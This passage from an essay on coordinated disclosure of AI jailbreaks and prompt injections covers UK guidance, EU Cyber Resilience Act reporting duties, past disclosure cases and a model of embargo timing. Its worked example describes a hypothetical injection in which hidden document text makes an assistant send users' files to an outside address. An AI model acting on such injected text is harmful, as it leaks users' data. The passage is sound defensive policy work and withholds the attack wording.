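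Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute, took a more favourable view in September 2025, when they published *From bugs to bypasses*, guidance on programmes for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. According to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should define clearly what counts as a success, look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique numbers. The agencies warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models.

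Concerns about liability are harder to answer. A report gives the developer written notice of a danger, and if someone later causes harm with the jailbreak, the victims could cite the report as evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from keeping records of risks, and suggest it could also lead them to leave reports unanswered. They give no example of a developer ignoring a report for this reason, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

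A clearing house would keep its own dated record of each warning, so a developer that didn't reply would still count as having been notified. That would encourage members to act but might discourage companies from joining. Legal protection for those that share and act on reports would make joining easier. In a May 2026 brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer protections. Existing protections can lapse. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle, the US government's new clearing house for software flaws, relied on liability protections due to expire at the end of September 2026, less than three months after its launch.

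A central collection of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues raise this danger, and they designed FLARE-AI to keep no copies of reports by default. But a clearing house can't grade a jailbreak or test it on several models without the text. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting prompts it no longer needs for retesting, storing descriptions separately from working text, and giving developers only the examples that affect them. Sending the text directly to ten companies avoids a single store but creates ten copies, and its security then depends on the least careful company.

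The last objection is that one global coordinator might not be able to handle every case. Manion of CERT/CC raised this doubt in 2018 and preferred a network of national coordinators. The objection is stronger against a clearing house for all AI products than against one for jailbreaks of the leading models. Perhaps a dozen developers would need to hear about such a jailbreak, while Piao and colleagues found 264 AI vendors in Gartner's lists alone, and thousands more companies use those vendors' products.

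CERT/CC may already be approaching its limits. The government set up Gold Eagle, which also receives reports through VINCE, partly because AI tools were finding software flaws faster than people could deal with them. A jailbreak sent through FLARE-AI could compete for attention with reports about hospital software or the Linux kernel. A common file format would let coordinators in different countries divide the work, as Manion wanted, without asking the finder to rewrite the report. They would still need to agree on who was in charge of each case.

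### What European law has required since September 2026

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of the Act's other rules, including those on secure design, apply from 11 December 2027.

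The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another measure that reduces the risk. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform. The report goes to the computer security response team in the country where the manufacturer is based and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, but can delay this for security reasons in exceptional cases.

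The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but don't have to inform the general public.

The reporting deadline starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without authorisation. A researcher's discovery doesn't meet this requirement. Adversa's demonstration of the Grok leak would not have been enough by itself, and neither would most of the reports that led to the cases in 2025 and 2026. The requirement keeps governments from receiving too many unproven reports, but a prompt injection may leave so few traces that a manufacturer never obtains the evidence.

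Whether the Act reaches a hosted model depends on how people use it. On 27 July 2026, the Commission published guidance, which isn't legally binding, on what the Act covers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software which runs remotely, and which users merely access, regularly falls outside. But a product includes its "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed that processing, or is responsible for its design and development, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Applied to AI products, this probably gives the following results:

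| What the customer uses | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot on a website | Outside |
| A coding assistant installed on a computer | Inside |
| The hosted model behind that assistant, from the same company | Inside, as part of the product |
| The hosted model behind that assistant, from another company | Model outside, assistant inside |

The Act could therefore cover a model when its developer's own program uses it but not when another vendor's program does. The other vendor would still have to report an exploited flaw in its product. This arrangement partly suits prompt injection. The law firm CMS argues that the weakness typically arises from how a company connects a model to documents, emails or web pages, and the vendor controls that connection. The arrangement suits jailbreaks much less well, since the developer trained the model to refuse and may be the only party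 that can improve its refusals.

The last row is the least certain. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) asked the Commission to explicitly exclude general-purpose cloud services unless they were designed for a particular manufacturer, arguing that another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, already covers their security. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which would benefit from the exclusion. The Commission may also publish guidance on how the CRA fits with the EU's AI Act, but the July document leaves that question for later.

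Under the Act, manufacturers report to governments, and the reporting duty doesn't require them to warn competitors whose products have the same weakness. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component. If the component is an open-weight model, its developer could receive warnings it would otherwise never get, though it still couldn't update the copies in use. A vendor that reaches a hosted model over the internet may have no such duty, so the vendor and the developer would need to agree by contract who reports a flaw to whom.

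## Choosing whom to tell and when: a worked example

The cases so far differ widely in how long the secret lasted and in what protection users had when it ended.

| Case | Common cause | Vendors | Time kept secret | How it became public | Fix at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | Processor design | 3 chip makers and their customers | 7 months | Outsiders worked it out | Partial |
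| KRACK | Wi-Fi standard | 15 listed that day | 3 months | Planned date | Good, though a later attack got round part of it |
| Dirty Frag | Linux kernel code | Nearly all Linux distributions | 8 days | An outsider read a public fix | One of two flaws |
| GPT-3 injection | Model design | 1 told | 4 months | Research paper, then Twitter | None |
| 2023 suffixes | Models that fail alike | 4 told | A few days | Planned paper | Filters for known examples soon after |
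| 2025 jailbreaks | Models that fail alike | 8 services | Up to 50 days | CERT/CC notice | Unverified |
| Comment and Control | Agents with too much access | 3 | 6 months from the first report | The finder's post | Partial |
| 2026 cryptography | Mathematics | Unknown | Unknown | Official warnings | Newer standards |

Longer secrecy did not reliably bring a better fix. OpenAI had no fix for GPT-3 after four months, while developers given a few days' warning soon blocked the published suffixes. Both leaks, Spectre and Dirty Frag, came mainly through changes to public source code, which is less of a risk with hosted models.

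### The economics of waiting

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. The vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The public body can therefore reduce the total harm by setting a shorter deadline for disclosure, and should shorten it further if some users can protect themselves without the patch.

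There is some evidence that deadlines speed vendors up. Project Zero compared reports about the same product over seven years and found that one vendor's responses had become 40% faster. Another vendor began releasing security updates twice as often. Project Zero chose both examples itself, so the usual effect may be smaller.

Other economists have focused on how publication helps attackers. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, point out that an update protects only the people who install it, while the announcement helps attackers work out the flaw. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, and concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. A hacker who can do so may well have the flaw already, whereas publication gives something valuable to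 one who would find searching difficult.

### A simple model

These ideas fit into a comparison between one week of secrecy and one week after publication:

harm per week in secret = a × u × L

harm per week in public = v × L

Here *a* is the chance that attackers already know of the flaw, *u* is the share of users who are unprotected, and *v* is the share still unprotected after a public warning. *L* is the weekly loss if attackers know of the flaw and no users are protected. After publication attackers certainly know, so *a* becomes 1 and drops out.

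If a share *w* of the unprotected users can act on a warning, then v = (1 − w) × u. Secrecy does less harm as long as *a* is below 1 − w. In other words, it is time to publish when the chance that the secret is still intact falls below the share of users who can act on a warning. If the secret has a constant chance *r* of reaching attackers each week, the longest worthwhile wait in weeks is

T = ln w ÷ ln(1 − r)

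unless a full fix arrives sooner.

This example compares two flaws, using invented numbers. Flaw A resembles a processor flaw. It is hard to find, and users can do little until the full fix arrives in week 26. Flaw B is a prompt injection that is much easier to find, but many users can switch off the feature that makes it dangerous. Its partial fix arrives in week 2 and prevents only a fifth of the harm.

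| Invented assumption | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per week that the secret reaches attackers | 1% | 10% |
| Share of users who can act on a warning | 10% | 60% |
| Fix | Full, week 26 | Partial, week 2 |

With *L* set at 100 units, total harm depends on the publication date as follows. The figures for A assume that everyone installs the full fix at once, and those for B cover one year.

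| Published | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2,340 | 1,680 |
| After week 2 | 2,163 | 1,629 |
| After week 4 | 1,990 | 1,614 |
| After week 13 | 1,257 | 1,757 |
| After week 26 | 323 | 2,244 |

Waiting for the full fix is justified for flaw A because the flaw has about a 77% chance of staying secret for 26 weeks, and a warning before then would help only one user in ten. For flaw B, the best disclosure date is after week 4, but disclosing at any time in the first month gives nearly the same result. Waiting the customary 90 days (about 13 weeks) would cause 9% more harm than disclosing on the best date, and waiting half a year would cause 39% more.

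The partial fix doesn't change the best date for B, because it prevents the same share of the harm, a fifth, before and after publication. A developer that wants three more months of secrecy to improve such a fix needs another reason, such as a realistic prospect of a much better fix.

The model treats the date of the fix as given, which is a serious weakness if Arora and colleagues are right that deadlines influence it. Suppose the finder of flaw A sets a 13-week deadline, and this makes the vendor finish in week 15 instead of week 26. Users are then exposed for two weeks after publication, but the total harm is 267 units, less than the 323 from waiting quietly for week 26. If the deadline doesn't affect the vendor, the total is 1,257. A finder should therefore ask for evidence of progress before agreeing to a long embargo.

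### When the numbers change

The longest worthwhile wait is very sensitive to both assumptions. These are the results in whole weeks:

| Chance per week that the secret reaches attackers | 10% can act on a warning | 30% can act | 60% can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 229 | 119 | 50 |
| 3% | 75 | 39 | 16 |
| 10% | 21 | 11 | 4 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The fix for flaw A is ready after week 26, so any figure above 26 means publishing with the fix. If the weekly risk rose from 1% to 10%, publishing after week 21, five weeks before the fix, would be better.

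Nobody has measured the weekly risk for prompt injections, but reports of ordinary bugs give a rough idea. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that more than one person reports "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program. If all the repeat reports came within 90 days, the rate would be about 3% a week. The 2017 estimate for Android, 20% within 90 days, works out to about 1.7% a week.

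The risk can also be far higher. A second researcher independently reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Hyunwoo Kim did, according to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026). jefftk favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time. Tom's Hardware reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, considers bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret". All this evidence comes from people who reported what they found, and attackers may be more or less successful at finding flaws than these people are.

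The model also assumes that attackers don't know about the flaw on the day it is reported. If there is a 20% chance that they already know, the best wait for flaw B drops from four weeks to two.

A more serious problem is that publication may attract attackers who would never have found the flaw. If these attackers doubled the weekly loss, the best wait for flaw B would rise from four weeks to 15. If they multiplied it by two and a half, publishing without a full fix would never be the best choice in the model. The case for an early warning about a prompt injection therefore depends heavily on how many new attackers it would attract.

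*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives evidence on both sides. It cites earlier work in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. But of the roughly 103,000 software flaws in its data that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers were known to have used only about 1.6% by late October 2026. In roughly two-fifths of those cases, they had started by the day of publication. Attackers apparently aren't interested in most published flaws, and they often already know about the others by the time they are published.

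The figures come from flaws with CVE identifiers, so they may not apply to prompt injections, which are harder to detect and often easier to copy. The safest response is to publish the warning separately from the attack technique. Telling users which feature to switch off can raise *w* without giving new attackers much help.

The decision model also leaves out growth in the number of affected products. With a weekly risk of 1% and few users able to act, its result would be to keep an unfixable flaw secret for more than four years. Companies would keep building products on the flawed AI model during that time, as they did with GPT-3 in 2022, so the possible loss would grow.

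### Two models and forty products

Now suppose that flaw B lets hidden text in a shared document make an assistant send parts of the user's files to an outside address. The flaw works on models from two developers, and forty products use one or the other. The three notification tiers that Art Manion described after Spectre and Meltdown fit this example fairly well.

The two model developers belong in the first tier. They can filter the attack in every product at once and train their next models to resist it better. But unlike Manion's originating vendors, they do not control the whole repair.

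The forty product vendors are in the second tier. They can make the assistant ask for approval before it contacts a new address. This may protect users better than anything the developers do, so it would be a mistake to treat the vendors only as recipients of someone else's fix.

Deployers are the third tier. There may be thousands of them, too many to tell in secret, so most should hear when the public does. Manion would make an exception for critical infrastructure that a flaw affects severely. A hospital whose assistant can read patients' records might qualify, but an office that uses the same product to tidy meeting notes would not.

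The hardest choice is when to tell the product vendors. Assume that each has a 0.5% chance per week of leaking the secret. The leak formula used for KRACK then gives about an 18% chance that at least one of the forty vendors leaks it in a given week. Also assume that vendors need a week to add the approval step, and that this step protects 70% of users.

If all forty vendors hear one week before publication, the extra risk of a leak adds about 15 units of expected harm. Their preparation prevents about 22 units in the first week after publication, so early notice is worthwhile, but not by much. If each vendor had a 1% chance of leaking, the added harm would rise to about 27 units, more than the preparation prevents.

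The result changes if users are concentrated in a few products. Suppose the ten largest vendors have 80% of the users. Telling only those ten adds about 4 units of harm and prevents about 18. Telling the other thirty as well adds another 11 and prevents only 4 or 5 more.

This arithmetic favours the arrangement that left FreeBSD out until December 2017. It counts every user equally but leaves out that the small vendors' customers would be the least protected on the day of publication. It also rewards large vendors for their size, since customers may move to whichever company hears first. A reasonable compromise is to tell the small vendors a few days after the large ones, but still before the public.

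### A dated plan

With these assumptions, and a report on 2 March 2027, the schedule could look like this:

| Date | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Both model developers and a coordinator | The full report, including the working text |
| 9 March | The ten largest product vendors | How the data gets out and how to stop it |
| 11 March | The other thirty vendors | The same |
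| 15 March | National response teams | The final text of the public notice |
| 16 March | Deployers and the public | The first notice |
| 15 April | Everyone | A technical description without the working text |

By 16 March, the chance that the secret has not leaked is about 69%, which is above the 60% share of users who can act on a warning. A week later it would be about 51%. Telling the vendors raises the risk of a leak, which shortens the best wait from four weeks to two.

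On 2 March, after testing the attack on both models, the finder reports it to both developers. The report gives the success rate on each model and proposes publication on 16 March. One developer could object that two weeks is too short to train a model and that a rushed change may do damage, as some of the Meltdown updates did. This is a good reason not to demand retraining by 16 March. The developers can add a filter first and continue retraining after publication, because secrecy would not make retraining much more effective.

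Bagnall argues that simultaneous patching matters more now that language models can help turn a patch into an attack. This is less of a concern for changes inside the two hosted models, so each developer can add its filter as soon as the filter is ready. Neither should announce its filter before 16 March.

On 9 and 11 March, the coordinator tells the product vendors to require approval before the assistant contacts a new address. Vendors can test the change without the attack text by openly asking the assistant to contact an unfamiliar address and seeing whether it waits for approval. Vendors with public source code should hold the change back until 16 March or release it without explaining why, since their code could reveal the attack route.

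The coordinator may not know who the forty vendors are. Their names would have to come from the developers' customer records, which are confidential, and some products reach a model through another company. The developers could pass on the coordinator's message themselves, but it would probably still miss some vendors. CERT/CC described its list of vendors affected by KRACK as "not exhaustive", and those vendors were much easier to identify.

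Telling the national response teams on 15 March gives them one day to prepare advice for hospitals and power companies. That may not help if the flaw leaks first, as Spectre did. An earlier warning would be more useful, but after Fable 5 the developers may fear that a government will order them to withdraw a model. The coordinator could reduce that fear by including test results for both models and a clear account of which products are dangerous. If a hospital system faces an immediate threat, the coordinator should tell its operator on 9 March, along with the large vendors.

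Project Zero's early notices are a useful model for the **first public notice on 16 March**. They give the vendor, product and dates but no technical detail, and Willis calls them "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines and six that had passed them. Five of those six were in Google's own Pixel and Android products, so the notices also show Google's own delays.

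For a prompt injection, those facts alone would be of little use, because readers already know that language models have this weakness. The notice on 16 March should also include:

- the two models and the products known to use them, with the status of each vendor's approval step
- instructions for turning off outside access or requiring approval
- the number of successful attacks before and after the partial fix, with the dates of the tests
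- a plain statement that the flaw remains, and the date when more detail will follow.

It should leave out the wording of the attack and the place where the text was hidden. A skilled reader might still work out the attack from the advice about outside addresses, but users need that advice. Publishing the bare facts on 9 March could reach a vendor missing from the coordinator's list, but it would also alert attackers to the flaw's existence a week before most products had any protection.

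The technical description comes out on **15 April**, 30 days after the notice. The wait follows Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, under which details normally come out 30 days after users can get a patch. The description can explain the type of attack, how the data got out, and how well each defence worked.

Project Zero's 30 days give users time to install a patch, but no patch removes the cause of flaw B. Some deployers will still be exposed on 15 April, and a longer wait might protect a few more. But most of those who respond to warnings will have changed their settings by then, and other developers need the description to test their own models. The coordinator can keep the working text private, giving it only to developers and vendors that need it for testing. Outside researchers would then have to trust the coordinator's results, so the coordinator should let at least one independent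 team repeat the tests.

If anyone finds evidence of an attack before 16 March, the schedule no longer makes sense. Even Project Zero's seven-day limit would be too long for flaw B. The coordinator could publish the first notice the same day, because users can turn off outside access without waiting for a patch. Some vendors would be unprepared and would probably complain, but their customers would know which feature to turn off.
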